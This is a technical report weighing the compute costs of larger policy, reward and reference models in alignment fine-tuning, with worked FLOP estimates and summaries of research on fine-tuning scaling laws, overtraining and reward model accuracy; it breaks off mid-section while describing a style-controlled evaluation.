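# Whether larger base models are worth their compute cost in alignment fine-tuning

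## How alignment fine-tuning works and what each step costs

Alignment fine-tuning further trains a language model to behave as its developers or users want, such as by answering the user's question, refusing some requests, and not inventing facts. It starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and usually involves several other models that score responses or keep the training stable. The developer chooses the size of each model. Larger models tend to improve quality but need more compute at every step, so the developer has to weigh a larger model against other uses of the same compute, such as training a smaller one for longer.

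### Base models and pretraining

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs at each layer. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and, after each prediction, adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is the base model. It holds a great deal of information about language and the world, but it has only been trained to continue documents, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT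 models, attributes such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave two approximations that are still widely used. A forward pass, in which the network processes a token and produces its output, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it has to cover both the network's weights and its inputs, as explained in the appendix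 to *CWM* (2025), a report on an open coding model. A training step therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token.

Pretraining a model on D tokens then takes about 6ND FLOP. A common rule of thumb sets D at 20 tokens per parameter. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own chess-playing language models against this rule. Under the rule, a 7B model needs 140 billion tokens and 5.9e21 (5.9 × 10²¹) FLOP, and a 70B model needs 1.4 trillion tokens and 5.9e23 FLOP. Ten times the parameters require a hundred times the compute because the number of tokens also grows tenfold. These totals, like all the worked totals below for 7B and 70B models, are this report's own arithmetic from the per-token rules.

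### Supervised fine-tuning

The first step after pretraining is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good example responses, written by people or by another language model, and trains the base model to imitate them using the same next-token method as in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on about 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), who describe NVIDIA's alignment software in *NeMo-Aligner*, call SFT an important prerequisite for the later steps because a base model without it is very unlikely to produce responses that follow instructions.

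Each pass over the data takes 6N FLOP per token. One pass over 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 4.2e18 FLOP for a 7B model and 4.2e19 for a 70B model, in both cases less than a thousandth of the pretraining compute given above. These figures exclude the wages of the people who write the examples, though wages may well be the larger expense.

### The reward model

Imitation requires somebody to write a good response, but choosing the better of two responses is often easier. In the next step, the developer shows people two or more responses to the same prompt, records which they prefer, and fits a reward model to these preferences. The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x.

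The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which takes the probability that people prefer response A to response B to be

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of two points 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response people chose and y_l the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower, and the update raises the chosen response's score relative to the other. Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero.

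People disagree about such choices, which limits what any reward model can learn. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Training a reward model takes 6N FLOP per token, like other training. With 50,000 comparisons, each of two 1,000-token responses, this requires 4.2e18 FLOP at 7B and 4.2e19 at 70B. Grouping the comparisons by prompt can avoid repeated computation. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses per prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and processing each pair separately would send each response through the model eight times. They instead processed all the pairs from one prompt together, so each response went through once. This also stopped the reward model from overfitting.

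The same group trained policies of up to 175B parameters but used only 6B reward models, because the smaller size saved a lot of compute and training a reward model at 175B could be unstable. This early choice was influential. The method does not require the models in the pipeline to be the same size.

Some developers replace the scoring layer with a judge, a model that gives its verdict in text. A judge uses 2N FLOPs for each token it reads or writes, so one that reasons at length before its verdict can use several times as much compute per response as a reward model of the same size.

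### Training the policy

The policy is the model whose responses the developer wants to improve. It starts as a copy of the SFT model and then goes through a repeated loop. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into generation, assessment and training. In generation, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. In assessment, other models or programs score the responses, and in training, an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

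A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and the loop raises its score by any route available. Beyond a certain point the score can go on rising while the true quality of the responses falls, a failure known as overoptimisation. To hold it back, Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ),

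where π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to response y, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the SFT model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The penalty can be light. In *NeMo-Aligner*, Shen and colleagues set it to 0.003 for a 70B model, at which a response that has become a thousand times more probable than it was under the SFT model loses about 0.02 points. Computing the penalty takes a second copy of the SFT model, the frozen reference model, which has to process every response.

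InstructGPT training also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities that alignment fine-tuning causes. This loss had shown up as lower scores on public language benchmarks. Training on each token of pretraining text takes another 6N FLOPs.

Four methods and reward types recur throughout the research on model size.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy. PPO also trains an additional model, the critic, to predict a response's reward from a partly finished version. The update then raises or lowers each token's probability depending on whether the response turned out better or worse than the critic predicted.

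Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group average, instead of using a critic. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), reasoning systems came to favour such methods because storing and training a critic takes a lot of memory and compute, and many researchers judged its estimates too unreliable to justify this.

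Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or a generation loop. For each comparison, it measures how much the policy has raised the log-probability of each response relative to the reference model, then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The drawback, as Besta and colleagues point out, is that the policy cannot explore behaviour outside the dataset.

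A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. The check takes almost no compute compared with a model's forward pass, and it needs no learned reward model. Such checks rarely exist for whether a response is honest, tactful or harmful. Much of the best-controlled evidence on model size comes from mathematics, so it describes a kind of training that takes less compute than the kind most alignment work needs.

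### Counting a run

Take PPO with one update per response. For every token of a response, the policy spends 2N generating it and 6N on the update, and the reference model spends 2N reading it. That makes 10N for the policy and its frozen copy, the figure that Shen and colleagues also use for GRPO in their chess study. The critic spends 2N on its predictions and 6N on its own update, or 8N. The reward model reads the response once, for 2N. The total is

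tokens × (10 × N_policy + 8 × N_critic + 2 × N_reward).

Suppose the run uses 100,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total. If all the models have 7 billion parameters, the run takes 1.4e19 FLOP. Papers often give compute in petaflop/s-days. Kaplan and colleagues define one petaflop/s-day as 8.64e19 FLOP, so the run takes 0.16 petaflop/s-days.

Raising only the reward model to 70B multiplies the compute for the run by 1.9. Raising only the policy and its reference copy multiplies it by 5.5, and using 70B models throughout multiplies it by 10. Enlarging the reward model adds less compute because it reads each response once and never changes during the run, while every parameter added to the policy is used in writing, checking and updating.

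The factor of 1.9 assumes that the critic stays at 7B and that the reward model has already been trained. Ouyang and colleagues initialised the critic from the reward model, as is typical. Doing so with a 70B reward model makes the critic 70B too, which raises the factor to 5.5, the same as for the larger policy. Training a 70B reward model on the 50,000 comparisons above takes 4.2e19 FLOP, three times as much as the whole all-7B PPO run. When reward model training is included, a 70B reward model with a 7B critic takes 3.8 times as much compute as the all-7B setup, or less if several runs share the reward model.

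These ratios depend on the algorithm. GRPO with a reward model takes 8.4e18 FLOP when all models are 7B. Using a 70B reward model instead multiplies that by 2.5, and using a 70B policy instead multiplies it by 8.5. Both multiples are this large because GRPO has no critic adding to the total. GRPO with a verifiable reward takes 7e18 FLOP, and its compute depends only on the size of the policy. DPO on 50,000 existing pairs needs about 8N FLOP per token (6N to train the policy and 2N for the reference model), or 5.6e18 FLOP in total, though someone has to generate and label the pairs beforehand.

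PPO can also reuse each batch of responses for several updates. With all models at 7B, going from one update to four raises total compute from 20N to 56N per token. The reward model still processes each response only once, so enlarging it to 70B now adds just 32% to that total.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that training a 3.09B model with GRPO for 300 iterations took 19,200 responses, 14.3 million tokens and 4.4e17 FLOP, at the same 10N per token. If the software computes the policy's earlier token probabilities in a separate pass, the rate rises to 12N and the total to 5.3e17 FLOP. Both totals exclude calls to the judge, which can add significantly to the compute used in alignment work.

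### What the count leaves out

The simplest omission is the prompt, which the models have to process as well as the response. In the chess study, Shen and colleagues include prompt tokens in their 10N, once for every response sampled. A prompt as long as its response would roughly double the total for large and small models alike, so the ratios in the example would hold.

The 2N and 6N rules also omit the compute that attention uses to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For training, *CWM* puts this at 6 × S × d × L per token, where S is the sequence length, d the network's width and L the number of layers. For a typical 7B shape (32 layers, width 4,096), it adds about 2% at 1,000 tokens and 60% at 32,000. Long chains of reasoning therefore take noticeably more compute than the 2N and 6N rules give.

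Generation takes up a much larger share of the time than of the operations. A model writes its response one token at a time, and the hardware fetches the parameters from memory again for each token, so the processors are idle for much of the time. In the main NVIDIA test, with a 70B policy and a 70B critic, generation took 35.8 of the 53.7 seconds in each step, although it accounts for only 2N of the 10N operations on the policy's side. Li and colleagues measured PPO with 4B models and a verifiable reward, and found that generation made up a ninth of the operations but 31% of the time (181 of 582 seconds). The GRPO run on the 3.09B model is consistent with this. Its logged steps took 5.71 hours, an average of about 21 trillion operations per second, which is a small fraction of the peak rate of one modern data-centre processor. Most developers pay for time on rented hardware, so a FLOP count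 understates the policy's share of the cost, because the policy is the only model in the loop that generates text (unless a judge takes part).

Memory can limit model size before cost does. Li and colleagues calculate that a model being trained with the usual optimiser takes up 16 bytes per parameter, and a frozen model takes up 2. A 7B policy and a 7B critic therefore need 112 GB each, and the 7B reference and reward models need 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, not counting the working memory needed to process text, and the processors in that study had 80 GB each. Replacing the 7B reward model with a 70B one raises the total to 378 GB, while using a 70B policy and reference model instead raises it to almost 1,400 GB. Frozen models are also easier to accommodate because a developer can compress them, run them on separate machines or, as the NVIDIA team did with the reference model, keep their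 weights in ordinary computer memory until they are needed.

Training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, most often with a method called LoRA, reduces memory use more than compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) assume that a LoRA update takes at least 85% as much compute as a full update, because the frozen parameters take part in every pass.

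### Three meanings of compute cost

Whether a larger model is worth its compute depends on which compute is counted. A university group that downloads an open base model pays only for the fine-tuning run, since somebody else has already paid for pretraining. Spending within the run can go to sampling, updates or feedback, which Wilhelm and Kao count separately. A company that must build its own base model pays for both pretraining and the run. Whoever offers the finished model to users pays to serve it for as long as people use it, and serving takes roughly 2N FLOPs for each token the model writes.

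The table applies all three meanings to the PPO example. The pretraining row assumes 20 tokens per parameter and counts one base model for each size used.

| Cost in FLOP (own arithmetic) | 7B throughout | 70B reward model only | 70B policy and reference only | 70B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO run | 1.4e19 | 2.7e19 (1.9×) | 7.7e19 (5.5×) | 1.4e20 (10×) |
| PPO run plus pretraining | 5.9e21 | 5.9e23 (101×) | 5.9e23 (101×) | 5.9e23 (100×) |
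| Serving 100 million responses of 1,000 tokens | 1.4e21 | 1.4e21 (1×) | 1.4e22 (10×) | 1.4e22 (10×) |

The ranking of the options by compute changes from row to row. For the group with downloaded models, a 70B reward model adds a modest amount of compute and a 70B policy adds a substantial amount. For a company that owns only a 7B base model, the two options take nearly the same compute, because both require pretraining a 70B model first, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning. For a company that already has both sizes and expects heavy use, training and running a 70B reward model adds about 5e19 FLOP, less than 4% of the compute needed to serve 100 million responses from a 7B policy, and the reward model isn't used to answer users' requests. A 70B policy adds 1.3e22 FLOP over the same 100 million responses, about 250 times as much.

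The same thing happens when a larger model learns faster. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples in pretraining to reach a given performance. Suppose this carried over to PPO so strongly that an all-70B pipeline needed only 5,000 responses to match what the all-7B pipeline achieves with 100,000. (The factor of 20 is invented for illustration.) The 70B run would then use 7e18 FLOP, half as much as the 7B run, and the group with downloaded models should choose the larger one. A company that had to pretrain its model would still need a hundred times more compute for the 70B version. One that already had both models and meant to serve the result would lose the saving after about 56,000 responses to users, after which the smaller model would use less compute overall.

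The pretraining row is the least certain of the three. Kaplan and colleagues observed that researchers usually train small models for longer than is compute-efficient, which narrows the gap. If both models see the same amount of text, the larger one takes ten times as much compute to pretrain, rather than a hundred times. Fine-tuning's share of total compute also varies. It is about 0.25% for the 7B model in the example. In the chess study's comparison of budgets, the smallest model (20 million parameters) did best when reinforcement learning took 5% of all compute at the low end of the budget range and 32% at the high end. When fine-tuning takes that much of the total, the length of the run matters even to a developer who also has to pretrain the model.

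Best-of-N sampling is an exception to the rule that helper models use no compute once training ends. The system generates N responses to each request (N here counts responses, not parameters) and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, so the reward model runs on every request. With 16 responses, a 7B policy and a 70B reward model, each answer takes 176 times as much compute as a single response from the 7B policy alone, and the reward model uses about nine-tenths of that compute.

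## Supervised fine-tuning on base models of different sizes

Supervised fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining or serving a model, so its compute cost seldom determines which base model to use. A developer therefore needs to know what a larger model adds after fine-tuning, and whether more or better examples would give a smaller model the same gains.

### A scaling law for fine-tuning

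The most systematic measurements come from a Google team, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They pretrained two sets of bilingual models, one in English and German and one in English and Chinese, at 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B and 16B parameters. Every model in a set saw the same text, about 283 billion tokens for English–German and 206 billion for English–Chinese. The team then fine-tuned the models on translation and on summarising news articles, with between 100,000 and 25 million examples when they updated all the parameters. The results fit the formula

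L(N, D) = A / (N^α × D^β) + E,

where L is the loss on test texts, N the number of parameters, D the number of fine-tuning examples, and E the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The exponents α and β set how quickly the rest of the loss, the reducible part, falls as the model or the dataset grows. A separate fit puts the number of pretraining tokens in place of N.

Doubling the model size divides the reducible loss by 2^α, and multiplying the fine-tuning data by k divides it by k^β. The two changes therefore have the same effect when k = 2^(α/β). The table applies this formula to the exponents for full fine-tuning.

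| Task (percentages and multiples are own arithmetic) | α | β | Fall in reducible loss: model doubled | Pretraining data doubled | Fine-tuning data doubled | Fine-tuning data equal to one doubling of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.15 | 30% | 14% | 10% | 11× |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 21% | 11% | 9% | 5.4× |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.087 | 15% | 7% | 6% | 6.8× |

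For a 1B model fine-tuned on 500,000 English–German sentence pairs, the law predicts a loss of 1.10, of which 0.35 is reducible. It predicts a loss of 0.99 for a 2B model trained on the same pairs. The 1B model would need about 5.5 million pairs to match that, more than the 4.5 million in the team's largest run on this task.

The comparison changes when measured in compute. At 500 tokens each, which is generous for a sentence pair, the extra five million pairs take 1.5e19 FLOP per pass through the 1B model. Pretraining a 2B model instead of a 1B one on 283 billion tokens takes an extra 1.7e21 FLOP, about a hundred times as much. A developer who has to pretrain the model would save compute by choosing the 1B and finding the extra pairs, if they exist. One who can download either model would do better with the 2B, unless heavy use makes serving the largest use of compute.

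These exchange rates are less precise than the formula suggests. The rate is constant because the formula multiplies the terms for model size and data. If the terms were added instead, each would reduce a separate part of the loss, so extra examples could never make up for a smaller model's shortfall, and the rate would depend on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues tested both forms on held-out runs. The multiplicative form had the lower average error on the two translation tasks (0.0048 against 0.0079 for English–German), but the additive form was slightly better on summarisation (0.013 against 0.014). They also fitted the effect of model size on only four sizes, keeping the 16B model for testing, and some of the predictions for that model had large errors.

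Another weakness of the 11-fold figure is that a larger model reduced loss most on English–German, where lower loss is the least reliable sign of better translations. Loss generally tracked output quality closely across model sizes, with correlations of −0.98 for English–Chinese and −0.97 for summarisation, but the correlation for full fine-tuning on English–German was only −0.18.

Some of the advantage of model size over pretraining data may come from a better balance between parameters and text. The team varied pretraining data only on the 1B model, between 84 and 283 tokens per parameter. That is far above the usual 20, so more text would probably have added little to such a small model. The 16B model had about 18 tokens per parameter, which is close to the usual ratio.

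Alignment data differ from the data in these experiments in kind and amount. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, which is well below the range of the full fine-tuning fits but within that of the LoRA runs, which used 8,000 to 100,000 examples. In those runs, β was between 0.025 and 0.081, so doubling the data cut the reducible loss by only 2% to 5%, while doubling the model cut it by 7% to 22%. Translation and summarisation also allow less variation among good answers than open-ended writing, which Zhang and colleagues caution may depend more on large and varied pretraining data.

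Later researchers have used the law more than they have tested it. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the data term to choose how much of each subject to include in a fine-tuning set, and treats model size as part of a constant. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) is closer to alignment because it reports scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. Scores rose at all three model sizes tested as the set of selected instructions grew from 10,000 to 50,000. More well-chosen examples can evidently still help with open-ended instructions, though the experiment doesn't show how much larger a model would have to be to give the same gain.

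### Separating the scale of pretraining from the scale of fine-tuning

A single loss figure also hides which abilities improved. A 70B chat model differs from a 7B one in what it learned during pretraining and in what fine-tuning then changed, and an ordinary comparison cannot tell the two apart. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to combine them at different sizes. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, computes the probability of each next token from three models:

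log p = log p(large base) + [log p(small fine-tuned) − log p(small base)] + constant.

The bracket measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the token's probability in the small model. Adding it to the large base model's log-probability estimates how the large model would behave after similar fine-tuning. The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The opposite combination adds the bracket from a pair of large models to a small base model's log-probability.

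The method is based on the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF. Any fine-tuned model is the optimal solution to that objective for some reward, and one such reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. The method computes this reward from models of one size and applies it to a base model of another size.

The paper uses the example of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The correct answer is Paris, and the year was 1955. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the large base model gives 60% to the year, 30% to Paris and 10% to a wrong city, because its output is usually factual but often doesn't answer the question. The small base model gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. After fine-tuning, the small model gives the year only 2% and each city 49%, so it nearly always answers with a place but is as likely to give the wrong city as Paris. Fine-tuning has multiplied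 the year's probability by 0.05 and each city's by 1.63. Applying these factors to the large model's probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% gives Paris 72%, the wrong city 24% and the year 4%.

Mitchell and colleagues compared the effects of base model size and fine-tuning scale in three families of open models: Llama-1, Llama-2 (7B and 70B) and Falcon (7B and 180B). They took 256 prompts from each of two sources, the Anthropic-HH dialogue dataset and a forum for plain-language explanations, and had GPT-4 judge the responses for factual accuracy and helpfulness. A large base model with small-scale fine-tuning achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality between the small fine-tuned model and the large one, but less of the gain in helpfulness. Large-scale fine-tuning on a small base model mainly improved helpfulness.

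"Scale of fine-tuning" here means the size of the fine-tuned model, not the number of examples, so the result doesn't imply that a small model with more data would gain the same helpfulness. The result also isn't purely about imitation, since the Llama-2 chat models had also gone through RLHF. The factuality measure is noisy. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether a response contained any factual error for 61% of 100 responses, about half of which contained one. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, which supports using GPT-4 but leaves plenty of room for error.

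One of their experiments bears directly on alignment. They fine-tuned one 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then combined the changes from fine-tuning in varying proportions. Replacing the 7B base model with a 70B one, with no further training, allowed more helpful responses at the same rate of harm. Correcting a large model's outputs with a small one can also save compute, but the result matters here because part of the improvement can be attributed to pretraining alone.

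### Better base models or more imitation data

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view of pretraining by studying imitation models. At the time, many open projects were fine-tuning small models on ChatGPT's answers and claiming to come close to its quality. The team fine-tuned three base models (GPT-2 at 1.5B and LLaMA at 7B and 13B) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

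Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Their ratings kept rising with the size of the base model but soon stopped improving as the amount of imitation data grew. The difference was wider on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, where larger base models scored steadily higher and extra imitation data added little or lowered scores.

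The figures for Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, show both the force of the conclusion and its limits. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 ChatGPT examples written for this kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Going from 7B to 13B added three to five points in every column. Broad imitation lowered the score at both sizes. But the 6,000 targeted examples raised the 7B model's score above the untuned 13B model's, and well above that of the 13B model trained on broad conversations. For a narrow, well-defined ability, choosing the right data improved the score more than nearly doubling the model's size. The paper's recommendation to improve base models holds for broad ability, where nobody can write targeted examples for every question.

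Its evidence on size is also confounded, because GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in age and pretraining data as well as in parameter count. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that they use size as a stand-in for base model quality. Only the comparison between 7B and 13B uses models from the same family.

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's manner quickly. With 20 million tokens, 99% of their answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 57% for the base model, and further data made little difference. The models also became less toxic as they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does. Alignment fine-tuning is meant to produce these gains, and they required neither a larger model nor much compute. The danger is that the models gained a confident tone without the knowledge to support it, and crowdworkers often failed to notice the errors. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that training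 a model on answers it has no basis for knowing may teach it to guess. If so, the same examples that make a larger base model more useful could make a small one less honest, although they did not test this.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Many developers improve small models by pretraining them on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to serve. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They used checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which are copies of the open model that its developers saved at different points in pretraining and published. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions using Anthropic-HH, chose the best learning rate (the size of each training update) for each one, and averaged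 three runs.

Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily as it was trained on more text. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The last 0.7 trillion tokens took roughly 4e21 FLOP and made the model a worse starting point for fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

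They explain it by a growing sensitivity to any change in the parameters. In a simplified linear network, pretraining learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose fine-tuning acts like random noise of size γ on the weights of a network of width d. Learning one more feature of strength σ then changes the loss after the noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ.

While σ is large, the expression is negative, so the new feature can still produce a net gain. Once σ falls below 2dγ², the harm from noise acting through the feature exceeds the feature's benefit, and further pretraining makes the modified network worse. This happens earlier when fine-tuning makes larger changes.

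The public OLMo checkpoints came from a single run, so they were saved at different learning rates as well as different token counts. To remove this confound, the team pretrained models of 15M to 90M parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Extended pretraining still eventually worsened the 30M model's general language prediction after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, and its performance on the fine-tuning task itself on two, even with a tuned learning rate.

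Larger models seem less prone to the effect. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7B OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the 1B model had seen at least 2,300 per parameter when it began to get worse. If the effect depends on this ratio, which the study did not establish, a 7B model would begin to get worse at around 16 trillion tokens. Larger base models would then be easier to fine-tune mainly because developers rarely train them on so many tokens per parameter.

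Two studies from 2026 suggest that the developer can avoid some of the damage without using a larger model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1B models on Anthropic-HH at different learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Fine-tuning always reduced general ability, but less so at lower rates, which probably require a longer fine-tuning run. Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate late in pretraining, which makes the loss more sensitive to small parameter changes. The final rate alone cannot explain overtraining, since the controlled pretraining runs in the earlier study all ended at a learning rate of zero, but longer pretraining runs also include more steps at low rates.

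Developers can also adjust weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each training step. They commonly set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from 0.5B to 4B parameters with different decay strengths and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, one of them safety alignment. Stronger decay gave better results after fine-tuning. For a 1B model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a strength of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3, with the same compute, gave the best average on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

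The usual pretraining indicators only partly predict how well a published base model will do after SFT. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, built 50 versions of a 1B model with different pretraining objectives and data, and developed new indicators to predict which of two versions would do better after SFT. These cut the error rate by more than half. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, trained more than 1,000 SFT models and found that some combinations of training data and task worked well on every base model, while the results of others varied substantially between models. SFT is cheap enough that a developer can fine-tune several candidates, including a smaller one, on the intended data and compare the results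 before paying to serve any of them.

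## Reward model size and accuracy on fixed comparisons

A reward model is a fine-tuned language model, so its developer also has to choose a base model for it. Developers usually compare candidates by holding back some of the human comparisons from training and testing each reward model on them. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response people chose, so random scores would give 50%.

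Because labelers disagree, even a perfect reward model would score well below 100%. Suppose each labeler independently picks the more popular response with the same probability q on every pair. Two labelers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT labelers implies that q is about 0.84. A reward model that always identified the more popular response would still match only 84% of individual labels, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 74% closes more than a quarter of the gap to 84%.

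Some researchers report the Bradley–Terry loss instead of accuracy. The loss also depends on how far apart the scores are, so two reward models with the same accuracy can have different losses. A model that is right on 70% of pairs, with a one-point gap between the scores in every pair, has an average loss of 0.61. With the same accuracy and three-point gaps, the loss is 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every response the same score.

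A reward model built on a larger base model might judge responses more accurately because spotting a false claim or a faulty proof takes knowledge and skill, which come largely from pretraining. A small model that cannot follow the content may rely instead on easily detected cues, such as length. However, training with a more accurate reward model can still produce a worse model.

### Early results from summarisation

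In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models with 160M to 13B parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling model size raised held-out accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the amount of data raised it by about 1.1%.

At those rates, doubling the model's size improved accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. Training compute would double with the larger model and triple with the extra data. The larger model also needs twice as much compute to score each response later, but the extra data would have required more work from labelers, who had already spent thousands of hours on the existing set. Using the larger model would probably have been cheaper for a team that already had it pretrained.

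The larger reward model was also more accurate on news articles, which were not in the reward models' training data. The 1.3B model's preferences matched labelers' on 62.4% of news summaries and the 6.7B model's on 66.5%, close to the 66.9% agreement among labelers. The 6.7B model was still biased towards longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose that version 76.4% of the time.

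### Fifteen million forum votes

Paid labels limit the scale of such experiments. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, instead used votes on public forums. For each pair of answers to the same question, it treated the one with more net votes as preferred. Of three forums tested with 800,000 pairs each, the question-and-answer network StackExchange gave the best results on every benchmark. Pairs from its mathematics site alone predicted general human preferences about as well as pairs from the whole network.

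The team then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs (roughly 30 billion tokens), using each pair once. They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on twelve outside test sets, which they divided into three groups.

Adversarial tests pair a good response with one that looks good but contains a false statement, misses the question or leaves something out. The loss on these tests fell as a power law in the number of training pairs at all three model sizes.

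Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one in coding, mathematics, factual knowledge or following precise instructions. The 1.5B model did not improve on any of the six test sets. The 7B model improved slightly on one coding set and on instruction following, but its loss rose on a harder coding set and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The 72B model improved on all six sets.

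Subjective tests use the choices of particular judges: visitors to the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, trained annotators (in the HelpSteer2 dataset), or GPT-4. On these tests, more training pairs did not steadily lower the loss at any model size. The 1.5B model's results differed clearly from those of the 7B and 72B models, which did not differ notably from each other.

Wang and colleagues call the objective pattern emergent, meaning that the ability appears only in larger models. Three sizes are too few to show where between 7B and 72B the change happens. Loss can also rise because the score gaps widen on pairs the model gets wrong, even if it makes no more mistakes.

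### Whether style explains the flat results

According to the team, the subjective results occur because reward models depend less on style as they get larger and train longer, while many of the judges still reward style. A reward model could then become better at assessing content without agreeing more often with judges who like long answers.

To test this, Wang and colleagues predicted each judge's choice from

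σ(α × D + β · Z),

where D is the difference between the two reward scores and Z holds the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. Fitting α and β to the judges' own choices gives every reward model the full benefit of the judges' taste in style, so the remaining differences between models should reflect content.

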